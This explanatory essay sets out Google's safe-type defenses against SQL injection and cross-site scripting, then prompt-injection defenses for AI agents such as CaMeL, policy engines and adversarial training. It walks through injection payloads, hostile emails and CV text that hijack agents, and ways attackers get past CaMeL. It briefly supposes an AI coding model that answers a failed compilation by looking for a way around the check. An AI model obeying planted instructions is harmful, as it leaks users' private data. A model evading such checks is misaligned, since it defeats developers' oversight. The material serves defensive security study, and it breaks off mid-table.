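# Christoph Kern's argument for structural security guarantees over model-level defenses

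## Injection bugs and the safe types that rule them out

Christoph Kern is a principal software engineer in Google's Information Security Engineering organization. He joined the company around 2004 and has spent much of his time there on security methods that work across hundreds of applications. Since at least 2014, he has argued that careful programming, testing and filters leave too many injection vulnerabilities in finished software, and that designers of languages, libraries and platforms should make these flaws impossible to write.

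An injection vulnerability is a flaw that lets a program interpret an outsider's text as instructions when it should treat that text as data. The two best-known kinds are SQL injection, which affects databases, and cross-site scripting (XSS), which affects web pages. Both persist despite being old and well understood. In a 2023 ranking of the most stubborn software weaknesses, XSS came second and SQL injection third.

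Kern presented his argument about XSS in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014). He and his Google colleagues Pei Wang and Julian Bangert measured the method's effects in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021). *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) extended the argument to all the tools programmers use, and *Safe Coding* (2025) gives the fullest account of the theory. Google Research's *Christoph Kern* page also lists a 2025 paper with Santiago Díaz and Kara Olive on AI agents, which plan and act through tools such as email and face a related attack, prompt injection.

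### How text turns into a command

SQL is the language in which programs put questions to most databases. In a Stanford lecture of June 2024, *Software Security @Scale*, Kern used the example of a web page on which a customer looks up an order. The program takes the order number from the page's address and pastes it into a query, roughly like this:

```
"SELECT ... FROM Orders WHERE customer_id = " + customerId
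    + " AND order_id = " + request.getParameter("id")
```

When customer 31337 asks for order 42, the database returns the row that satisfies both conditions. An attacker can edit the address so that the order number reads `42 OR 1=1`. The query then ends:

```
WHERE customer_id = 31337 AND order_id = 42 OR 1=1
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so a row now qualifies if it is this customer's order 42 or if one equals one. The second condition is always true, so the database returns every customer's orders.

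Injection can change data as well as expose it. Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes a password-reset form that builds its query around a secret token from the user's request. An attacker who sends `' or username='admin` as the token closes the quotation early, adds a condition and resets the administrator's password.

Cross-site scripting is the same fault with a browser instead of a database. A browser receives a page as text that mixes markup, JavaScript and ordinary words. *Securing the Tangled Web* describes a hypothetical photo-sharing site that notifies people when another user invites them to view an album. The site pastes the album's title into the notification. If a malicious user puts a script in the title, the invited person's browser runs it, and the script can do anything on the site that the victim can.

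### Why the bugs persist

Kern's diagnosis starts from the fact that a query operation behaves properly only if nobody untrustworthy has influenced the structure of the query. He calls this kind of condition a safety precondition, which must hold just before an operation runs for the operation to behave properly. For example, reading the tenth element of a list has the safety precondition that the list has at least ten elements. Kern calls an operation "risky" if the programmer has to ensure its safety precondition.

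The precondition of a query is hard to check because it depends on where the text came from. A string is a sequence of characters with no record of their origin, so the program cannot verify the precondition by inspecting the string when it runs the query. Somebody has to trace the text back through the program, often into distant code. If a function `getWidgetsBy(criterion)` pastes its argument into a query, the function inherits the query's precondition, and so does any code that passes its own argument to the function. On the photo site, the album title in the notification comes from a server, which fetched it from storage, where another user had put it. The programmers who write the page may believe that the server team has already cleaned the text, while the server team believes that the page's programmers will do it.

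Even someone who remembers to clean the text can leave it unsafe by applying the correct steps in the wrong order. One slide in Kern's lecture shows a program that cleans text first for HTML and then for JavaScript before placing it in a link's click handler. The HTML step turns an attacker's apostrophe into the code `&#39;`, which leaves nothing for the JavaScript step to neutralize. The browser then decodes `&#39;` back into an apostrophe before it runs the handler, and the attack succeeds.

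A large web application can have hundreds of places where such a mistake is possible, and one mistake is enough to make it vulnerable. Hypothetically, if programmers got each place right 99.9 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a program with 1,000 such places would be free of these mistakes only about 37 percent of the time. The argument is stronger for bugs that can occur in more places. In an April 2024 episode of the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, Kern estimated that a large program may contain only tens of database queries, whereas a C or C++ program may follow a pointer into memory in tens of thousands of places. He also accepts, in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, that an expert can read a small, self-contained program and vouch for it. His argument is about organizations where hundreds of teams keep changing very large programs.

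Testing cannot establish the guarantee Kern wants. *Secure by Design at Google* (Kern, 2024) requires the query to be safe at every place that queries the database, in every state the program can reach and for every input. Tests cover only some executions, and an attacker can choose others. Human reviewers and automated analyzers have trouble following text across several programming languages and data stores. Kern granted in 2014 that inspection and testing find some of the bugs, perhaps most, but objected that nobody could be sure how many remained. Filters that look for attacks on a running application also miss some. Wang and colleagues point out that these filters block only known categories of attack, that skilled attackers can get around them, and that some have security problems of their own.

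Kern considers a single injection bug a programmer's mistake, but he sees a class of bugs that keeps turning up in the work of competent people as a design flaw in their tools. In *Secure by Design*, he compares such tools to an extension cord with a plug on each end. The cord would carry current, but a user who plugged in the wrong end first would be left holding live metal prongs, and a warning label would do little to help. Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also wants recurring weaknesses eliminated at the source, with the burden on software makers instead of defenders.

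### Building the precondition into a type

The remedy begins with a stricter precondition. What a programmer really wants is for the query to mean what he or she intended, and no compiler can check an intention. Kern substitutes the condition that the query consist only of text the programmer wrote. In symbols, a query is trusted if

*sql = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ*

and each piece *sᵢ* is a compile-time constant, meaning text that stands in the program's source code and cannot change when the program runs. The stricter condition excludes some harmless queries, such as one into which the program pastes a number after checking that it contains only digits. In exchange, a compiler can verify it.

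Programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and strings, and a type checker rejects a program that supplies one type where another belongs. Google's engineers defined a new type, `TrustedSqlString`, as a thin wrapper around an ordinary string. The stricter precondition is the type's invariant, a property that holds for every value of the type throughout that value's life. `TrustedSqlString` is a safe type, meaning that programmers can build its values only in ways that keep a security property true.

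Programmers make these values with a builder whose `append` operation accepts only compile-time constants. In Java, an additional compiler check enforces this restriction. According to Google's book, Go's own rules are enough, because the operation takes a private type that code elsewhere cannot name, and Go automatically converts string literals to that type but not string variables. The engineers also changed the database interface to accept a `TrustedSqlString` instead of a plain string.

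That leaves the order number, which has to come from the customer. It travels separately, as a bound parameter. The query text contains a placeholder, the program supplies the value alongside, and the database works out the structure of the query from the text alone. In the style of Kern's slides, the old way of writing the orders page no longer compiles:

```java
// Rejected: part of the argument comes from the request
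qb.append(" AND order_id = " + request.getParameter("id"));
```

The compiler stops at this line and reports that the argument is not a constant. The following version passes:

```java
// Accepted: constant text, with outside values bound separately
TrustedSqlStringBuilder qb =
    TrustedSqlString.builder("SELECT * FROM Orders");
qb.append(" WHERE customer_id = :customer");
qb.append(" AND order_id = :order");
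query = db.prepareQuery(qb.build());
query.bind("customer", customerId);
query.bind("order", request.getParameter("id"));
```

If an attacker now sends `42 OR 1=1`, the database treats the whole phrase as an order number, and no order has that number. Programs can still vary their queries as they run. Kern's example is a search that adds a condition on the number of "likes" only when the user asks for one. Both pieces of the query are constants, and the program only decides whether to join them.

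A few applications cannot follow the rule. A data-analysis tool, for instance, has to run whatever SQL its user types. For such cases Google provides a separate type that accepts any string, but programmers need a security engineer's approval to use it. One engineer on a rota handles these and similar requests part-time for hundreds to thousands of active developers.

### Why the check covers a whole program

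To establish this guarantee, experts need to read only two small modules, even if the rest of the program runs to millions of lines. The first is the builder, where they check that every value it produces obeys the invariant. They reason by induction: a constant is text the programmer wrote, joining two such texts gives text the programmer wrote, and the builder offers no other way to make a value. The second module wraps the raw database call, and experts confirm that any query obeying the invariant satisfies the call's precondition. Kern calls such a module a safe abstraction because it ensures all the preconditions of the risky operations it contains, leaving none to its callers. Other code can pass a `TrustedSqlString` through any number of functions, and the type checker confirms at each one that the value has the required type.

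Kern took the idea from formal verification, which means mathematically proving that programs behave correctly. Its basic statement, {*P*} *S* {*Q*}, means that if *P* holds before the code *S* runs, then *Q* holds afterwards. If a function *f(x)* needs *P(x)* to be true, every caller has to prove *P(x)*, and the obligation can spread to the callers' callers. Kern puts *x* inside a type *W* whose invariant is *P*. The code that creates a *W* establishes *P* once, and *f* relies on it. The code in between only has to pass along a *W*, which ordinary type checking checks.

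Safe types can't guarantee protection against injection if programmers can still make raw database calls. Google's tools therefore reject direct use of risky operations by default. Security experts control the list of exceptions and review each module before adding it.

Web pages need more machinery because HTML has no equivalent of a bound parameter, and text that is harmless in one part of a page can be dangerous in another. To prevent XSS in JavaScript running in the browser, Wang and colleagues searched the web's technical specifications by hand for operations that can make a browser execute text as code, then extended Google's compilers to reject them. Replacement operations accept six safe types, including `SafeHtml` for markup and `SafeUrl` for links. A programmer can get a `SafeHtml` value from constant text or from a sanitizer that removes anything a browser might execute. A template,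 which is a page with gaps for outside text, also produces one, because the template software processes inserted text according to the kind of gap it fills. A programmer can also convert any string directly, but the compiler blocks each such conversion until a security expert has reviewed it.

### Results at Google

Kern said in November 2025 that hundreds of complex web applications built on these frameworks had together averaged less than one XSS report a year over the preceding several years. Nobody had reported a SQL injection vulnerability in the hundreds of applications that use the safe database interfaces for more than a decade. By comparison, a single large application such as Gmail tended to have tens of XSS vulnerabilities a year around 2014, according to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*.

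These are counts of reported bugs, which may differ from the number present. They come from the company that built the defense, and there was no control group. The earlier studies allow a closer look at cause and effect. One of Google's largest applications had 31 XSS bugs recorded for 2012, before its programmers moved to the new templates in early 2013, and four in the year to mid-2014. A second application, still halfway through the change, went from 21 to nine. Kern called such figures anecdotal in the 2014 article because the size of the code and the training of the programmers also affect them.

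In the 2021 study, one heavily developed product had ten browser-side XSS vulnerabilities in the year before adoption, two in the year of adoption and one in the year after. Across the company, the share of such bugs among high-priority outside reports fell steadily from early 2018, when the compiler checks became mandatory. Wang and colleagues concede that other security measures introduced in the same years could explain part of the fall. The location of the remaining bugs is better evidence. Google had exempted old code from the checks, and this code accounted for a growing proportion of the bugs even as the amount of it shrank. A general loss of interest among bug hunters would not produce that pattern, but better habits among the people writing new code might. The evidence for the types is therefore strong but not conclusive.

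Programmers appear to have accepted the restrictions easily. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1 percent of Google's more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption from any check. Google had tens of thousands of web developers, but during a five-month period early in the rollout, security experts received fewer than eight exemption requests a week on average. In the podcast, Kern attributed some of this to having the engineers who designed the interfaces also answer questions about them, which gave those engineers a strong reason to make the interfaces easy to use.

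### Limits that Kern states

The strength of the guarantee depends on the programming language. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, has a deliberately unsound type system, so a value may not have the type the program declares for it. Wang and colleagues show how two lines of code can exploit this to get a dangerous link past their own compiler check. Java's type system is sound, but its reflection feature lets one part of a program alter the private contents of another. Go does not let reflection alter private fields, and Rust has no built-in reflection. The guarantee also depends on the experts' reasoning about the core modules, which is mostly informal, and a reviewer can overlook an error there.

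`TrustedSqlString` also has a hole, which Kern describes. A determined programmer could write a function that takes an attacker's text one character at a time, looks up each character in a table of constants and appends the matching constant to a query. The program would compile because every piece comes from the source code, but the attacker would still control the query. Kern reports that this has not been a significant problem at Google, since such code is so plainly improper that a trusted developer is very unlikely to write it. The method protects well-meaning programmers from their own mistakes but gives no assurance against one who wants to let an attacker in.

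That assumption needs re-examining now that AI models write much of the code. In the 2024 lecture, Kern applied his rule to human and AI authors alike because both make mistakes. The rule works well for an AI model that merely forgets to bind a parameter, because the compiler catches the omission whoever made it. His reassurance about the character-by-character trick is based on experience with trusted human developers, and it would not extend to a model that responds to a failed compilation by looking for a way around the check.

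The remaining limit is the work required, most of which comes at the start. Someone has to design the safe types, write the builders and make the compiler enforce them, and existing programs then have to change. Kern says the effort of converting old code ranges from modest, where tools can make most of the changes, to very significant. In the product that the 2021 study followed, a few tens of engineers needed about a year to clean up most of the old code. Google also had advantages that many organizations lack, since nearly all its code sits in one repository, passes through the same compilers and undergoes mandatory review. Wang and colleagues list these among the conditions that reduce the effort, and an organization without them should expect more work.

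## From SQL injection to prompt injection: where the comparison holds

An agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal by planning and taking actions through tools, such as reading and sending email. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, does the planning. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

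Kern described prompt injection in the last slides of his 2024 Stanford lecture. In his example, a user asks an agent to summarize the important emails from last week. One message has the subject line "Important!!!" and contains an instruction to forward emails from the user's bank, followed by gibberish of a kind that attackers construct to make a model more likely to obey.

Kern listed two ways to limit the harm. Developers can give every tool well-defined powers, so that a mailbox reader can only read and a separate tool sends email. They can also restrict harmful or irreversible actions, for instance by making the agent ask the user first. Neither measure stops the model from obeying the email. Kern listed that problem under research, asking whether a model's architecture could separate "control" from "data." He also wanted better automated reasoning about whether a tool's use fits its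 context. According to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google Cloud's agent platform now uses a design for this by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, which compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent before they run.

### One channel for commands and data

The separation Kern asked about is what bound parameters provide in a database, and prompt injection owes its name to that parallel. Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term in 2022, explains in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, that he saw the same mistake as in SQL injection: a program joins trusted and untrusted text into one stream. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, write the ordinary use of a model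 as

*F(p ‖ d)*

where *F* is the model, *p* is the prompt that describes the task, *d* is the data and ‖ joins two strings. The vulnerable orders page built its query in the same way. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find a precedent in older telephone networks, which sent control tones over the voice channel, where callers could forge them.

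The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Chen (2026), in *Prompt Injection, Program Analysis for Security*, a lecture at the University of Maryland, notes that a database parses a query's structure before it inserts bound parameters. It can do so because SQL's grammar defines what counts as an instruction. Narisetty and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

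Types cannot separate trusted instructions from untrusted text inside a model. A program could give the user's request one type and an email another, and a compiler could keep them apart until the program called the model. The model would then receive both as one sequence of text, and nothing inside it would enforce the distinction. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) advise developers to mark off the parts of a prompt clearly, but acknowledge that current models "do not provide rigorous separation" between them. They add that many agents plan in a loop, reading the result of each step before choosing the next, so malicious text has a new chance to influence the plan at each step.

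### The case against the comparison

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published an objection to the comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, writes that many security professionals with web experience assume the two attacks are alike and that this assumption is dangerous. David C grants that they look alike. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the candidate's data has acted as an instruction.

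A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Successful defenses against SQL injection enforce this distinction, and those against cross-site scripting and memory overflows enforce a similar one. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritize real instructions and marking some text as data all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection.

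David C proposes a different comparison, to the "confused deputy," a program that an attacker tricks into misusing privileges the attacker does not have. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable." He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain direct use of every tool the model can call, and to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases, and receded only after a decade of breaches.

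David C's account of the model agrees with what Díaz and colleagues concede, and it is compatible with structural defenses, which he recommends. He wants ordinary software to constrain what the system can do, and he cites the CaMeL paper, which Kern co-wrote, as one of the first major publications on this approach. He also endorses the rule that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the agent in Kern's example could no longer forward mail once it opened a stranger's message. But David C's objection does lower expectations, since safe types nearly eliminated a class of bug at Google, whereas he expects only to make successful attacks rarer and less harmful.

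### Rules outside the model

A structural defense limits what can happen if a model follows instructions it shouldn't. It aims for a structural guarantee, a property that the system around the model enforces for every input under stated assumptions.

Díaz and colleagues describe one such mechanism, the policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model that intercepts each action the agent proposes. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, based on whether the action is irreversible or involves money, the current context and sometimes the agent's earlier actions. In their example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The limit holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, because the engine compares a number with a threshold and does not interpret the text. A hijacked agent could still make a purchase under $100,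 and could repeat it unless another rule took earlier purchases into account.

Another of their rules stops an agent from emailing anyone outside the organization just after processing data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. In the case of Kern's email, this would block the forwarding of the bank's messages, but only if the system already regarded the attacker as suspicious. A stricter rule would also block agents from doing what users want. Díaz and colleagues observe that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user asked for or may be theft, and that it is hard to distinguish the two with a simple rule.

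Google has continued to recommend this kind of control. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) considers agents that can issue refunds and change databases. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* explains that instructing such an agent never to refund more than an order's value is not enough, because an injection can bypass the instruction and an update to the model can change how it responds. Google's design instead checks actions against fixed rules, and the database verifies a cryptographic signature on every change an agent makes.

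### How CaMeL keeps the plan away from the data

A policy engine acts after the model has processed the hostile email and selected an action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the email away from the model that selects actions. Chen credits the system to Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan, Hayes, Carlini, Fabian, Kern, Shi, Terzis and Tramèr.

It builds on Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposes dividing the work between two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. Ordinary software passes material between them under variable names, so the privileged model can request a summary of `$VAR1` without being given its contents.

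In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It writes the whole plan before any component reads the mail, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries it out. For Kern's example, the plan might look like this:

```python
emails = get_emails(since="last week")
summary = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Summarize the important messages in [emails]")
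show_to_user(summary)
```

The attacker's message enters when the interpreter runs the first line. The quarantined model reads it in the next step and may try to obey it, but cannot forward anything, because whatever it writes becomes the value of `summary`. The plan has no step that sends mail, and the privileged model, which could have added one, never sees the message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent stays within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

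A fixed plan is not enough protection when the task involves sending something. Willison relays an example from the CaMeL paper in which a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes from their last meeting. The privileged model plans to find the notes, have the quarantined model extract both details, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original two-model design would then send the document to the attacker.

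CaMeL therefore attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to the values in the program. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). An address that the quarantined model extracts from untrusted notes is also untrusted. Just before a tool runs, a policy written as a small Python function checks the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Under a policy like the one Willison describes, the system sends the email only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise it can ask the user.

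### What an attacker can still do

In Kern's example, CaMeL keeps the bank's messages from leaving the mailbox, but the attacker can still influence the summary. The quarantined model might leave out a genuine fraud warning or report that the bank wants the user to call a certain number. Nikolaou and colleagues note that an injection reaching this model can only alter the value of a variable, but here the user reads and acts on that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL checks the data that goes into tools but not the agent's final output, so a summary can pass a hidden instruction on to the user. In 2023, Willison imagined a message that would persuade users to paste an encoded copy of their private data into a website in return for a funny picture of a monkey.

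An attacker can also influence choices that the plan leaves open. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier if an email confirms delivery. The plan already contains the payment, and a false confirmation would trigger it. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, untrusted data can affect which planned branch the agent takes but cannot create a new one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues exploited this in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent's routine step for dismissing such notices took it to an attacker's site. Policies help little here because a click might log the user in or delete data, depending on its position on the screen.

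The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so if a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, that text gets the user's authority. The guarantee depends on accurate labels too, but CaMeL's labels follow only the steps a program takes, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips.

Another gap appears when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL but without any policies on its labels. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to send the details to an outside email address as well. The coordinating agent never exposed its own privileged model to that text, but it pasted the summary into its request to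 the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. The researchers' remedy gives each agent separate inputs for trusted instructions and untrusted values, just as bound parameters keep values separate from the text of a SQL query.

### Which parts of safe types carry over

Chen presents bound parameters among the classic defenses that agent designers can learn from, then turns to CaMeL. Bound parameters and CaMeL both set the structure before admitting outside data. The more detailed comparison with Kern's safe types below is inferred from how the systems work, not taken from Kern or Chen.

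The clearest similarity is that the SQL and prompt injection defenses both rely on provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from. `TrustedSqlString` accepts text because a programmer wrote it, regardless of its content, and CaMeL's labels record a value's source, not whether it looks malicious. Both defenses also check provenance at the point of use. Google's database interface rejects an ordinary string, and a CaMeL policy can reject an address from an untrusted source just before the email is sent.

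A compiler rejects an unsafe query before the program runs, while CaMeL checks labels during the run. Nikolaou and colleagues move some of the checking earlier. Their software converts the agent's plan into a model of every path it could take, then searches for a path that breaks a rule, for example by sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it rejects the plan before any tool runs and gives the privileged model an example of the violation so that it can repair the plan. This comes close to Kern's principle that insecure code should not compile.

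Jacob and colleagues use types more directly. Their quarantined model can pass information to the privileged one only as numbers, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a new instruction. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. A review that orders the agent to buy something else can at most affect these scores. As with a safe type, the restriction applies to every possible input, but it does not make the information true. A dishonest review can still give a product a high score, though Jacob and colleagues do not count such deception as prompt injection.

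The small trusted core has only a partial counterpart in CaMeL. CaMeL's core includes the interpreter, the labels and the policies, which experts can inspect much as they inspect Google's query builder. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof of soundness, and they offer an alternative system with a computer-checked one. But the core also includes the privileged model, which nobody can inspect as they would a short module. Isolation protects this model from the attacker's text, but it can still make mistakes. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to "email Mike about the project update" and picks the wrong Mike.

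Google's Chrome browser relies more on learned models. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes an agent whose planning model does read web pages. A second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, approves or rejects each proposed action. It receives only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. The decision still depends on a model's judgment, however. Chrome also has fixed rules, such as asking the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones.

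CaMeL lacks a protection that safe types provide. A database never executes a bound parameter, so an attacker's text is harmless there. CaMeL's quarantined model may well follow the attacker's instructions, and the surrounding system only limits the consequences.

The other missing feature is a rule that fits every application. In his lecture, Kern described common security defects as "almost entirely orthogonal to application domain," and hundreds of Google's products use the same definition of a trusted query. No comparable definition exists for a safe email, because forwarding a bank statement is right if the account holder wants it sent to an accountant but wrong if the request comes from a stranger's message. Someone has to write and maintain policies that distinguish such cases, and Willison reports that the CaMeL paper lists this among the system's main limitations.

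## Why adversarial training and classifiers are judged insufficient alone

Instead of writing such policies, developers can leave the judgment to a language model. A model can read both the user's request and the stranger's email, and can often recognize that forwarding a bank statement isn't part of the task. Díaz and colleagues call such defenses "reasoning-based." They are model-level defenses, which rely on a model's learned behavior. Google uses them, but Díaz and colleagues argue against relying on them alone.

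### How the defenses work

Adversarial training changes the model that runs the agent. Developers train the model on many example attacks, each paired with the response they want, which is usually to ignore the planted instruction or flag it. They hope the model will then resist new attacks.

Developers often combine training with delimiters and role tags, which separate the user's text in a prompt from text that comes from outside. For example, a developer might put a distinctive marker before and after an email and tell the model not to obey anything between them. The markers work only to the extent that the model has learned to respect them.

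A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that classifies inputs or outputs as suspicious or harmless. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). One compares the retrieved text with the agent's response for signs that the agent followed instructions in the text. The other receives only the user's request and the response, and checks whether the two fit together.

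A model can also examine the agent's plan and estimate how likely it is to end badly. A high estimate can trigger a review of the plan or make the policy engine apply stricter rules.

### The argument of the 2025 paper

Díaz and colleagues' first premise is that these defenses are non-deterministic, meaning that a model can respond differently to the same input. A model that ignores a malicious email in a test may still obey it later. This premise matters less than the others, because developers could remove most of the randomness and still not know which emails would fool the model.

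The argument depends more on the premise that new attacks can still fool a model in unpredictable ways. Experts can vouch for Google's query builder on every possible input, which nobody can do for a large language model. Shi and colleagues note that formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, and that nobody can list all possible attacks for a model to train on.

The last premise is that an agent may take irreversible actions, such as deleting a large amount of data or disclosing a passport number to an attacker.

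Díaz and colleagues conclude that model-level defenses are "inadequate, on their own, for scenarios demanding absolute safety guarantees," especially where actions are critical or irreversible. They say these defenses still make attacks significantly harder and more expensive, and they put them in a second layer alongside deterministic controls such as the policy engine, which they also consider insufficient alone. The conclusion follows for any task that needs a guarantee, but how many tasks need one depends on how often the defenses fail and how much harm a failure does.

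### Why a low failure rate is not a guarantee

Suppose each attack has a probability *p* of succeeding, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is 1 percent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Over 300 attempts, it is about 95 percent. To keep that probability to 1 percent over 100 attempts, developers would have to reduce *p* to about 0.01 percent. With bound parameters, the risk does not grow with repeated attempts, because every malicious order number is harmless.

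A 1 percent rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that figure from a test by the AI company Anthropic, which used an adversary that adapted its attacks, and calls it "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem."

Real attempts are not independent, however. A message that has fooled a model once will probably fool it again. In the extreme case, a message fools either every copy of a model or none. If 100 people's agents read it, there is a 1 percent chance that it fools all of them. The expected number of successes is still one, as it would be if the attempts were independent, but correlation replaces frequent small losses with a rare large one. Agents are exposed to this risk because so many people use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to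 a thousand inboxes.

Test results fall between the two extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan broke through Claude Opus 4.5's defenses 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would have been about 38 percent with ten attempts and 99 percent with 100.

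Attackers who adapt raise *p* as they learn what works. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against prompt injection. A measured failure rate therefore applies only to the attacker used in the test, and a better attacker may do far more damage.

### What training did for Gemini

Shi and colleagues measured this difference in experiments on Google's Gemini models. They gave Gemini an email tool and a calendar tool, and had a simulated user ask for a summary of an email or meeting invitation that contained an attack. The attack succeeded if the model used a tool to pass on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker did not know the information or the conversation, so the same planted text had to work on many users.

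Three automated methods searched for such text. In every setting, at least one method succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to produce.

The researchers then used adversarial training in developing Gemini 2.5. They collected thousands of successful attacks and paired them with responses that ignored the planted instruction and did what the user had asked. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to check whether the training would also work for an unfamiliar tool.

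Averaged over the three methods and two tools, the success rate fell from about 89 percent to 42 percent. On the calendar task, the rate for a method that searches among random strings dropped from 98.6 percent to zero. The rate for the most successful method, which generates ordinary sentences, dropped only from 100 percent to 94.6 percent. On the email task, which resembled the training data, that method's rate fell from 99.8 percent to 53.6 percent.

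These figures are for the model without Google's other safeguards. They also do not isolate the effect of training, because Gemini 2.5 was generally more capable. Shi and colleagues think this greater capability probably limited the improvement, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

An easier test would have given a much more favorable result. Before designing attacks for Gemini 2.5, the researchers tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent on Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that defenses tested only against fixed attacks offer "a false sense of security."

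The results give mixed support to the claim that adversarial training makes attackers work harder. On the calendar task, the most successful method found its best attack after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 for Gemini 2.0. On the email task, it also needed fewer queries to Gemini 2.5, but the resulting attack worked on only about half as many users.

A second defense helped much more. The researchers added a warning after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information, and the rate fell from 94.6 percent to 6.2 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably works better in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra tool call, than it would against more complex attacks. They also used the same three search methods in training and testing, so the protection against other methods is unknown. They call adversarial training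 necessary but not sufficient.

### Results from 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, in 37 scenarios that include stealing data and making unauthorized payments. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most others.

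These scores depend on which attacks are tested. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its rate within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In the September card, which covers nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, its rate is 4.8 percent, though other changes to the test may explain part of the increase.

A stronger attacker makes a larger difference. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, then lets it make 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports results for the existing version of Shade and for a new one that Gray Swan trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows these results with and without "probes," which check material from tools for planted instructions before the model acts on it. All the models used extended reasoning.

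| Model | Shade version | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
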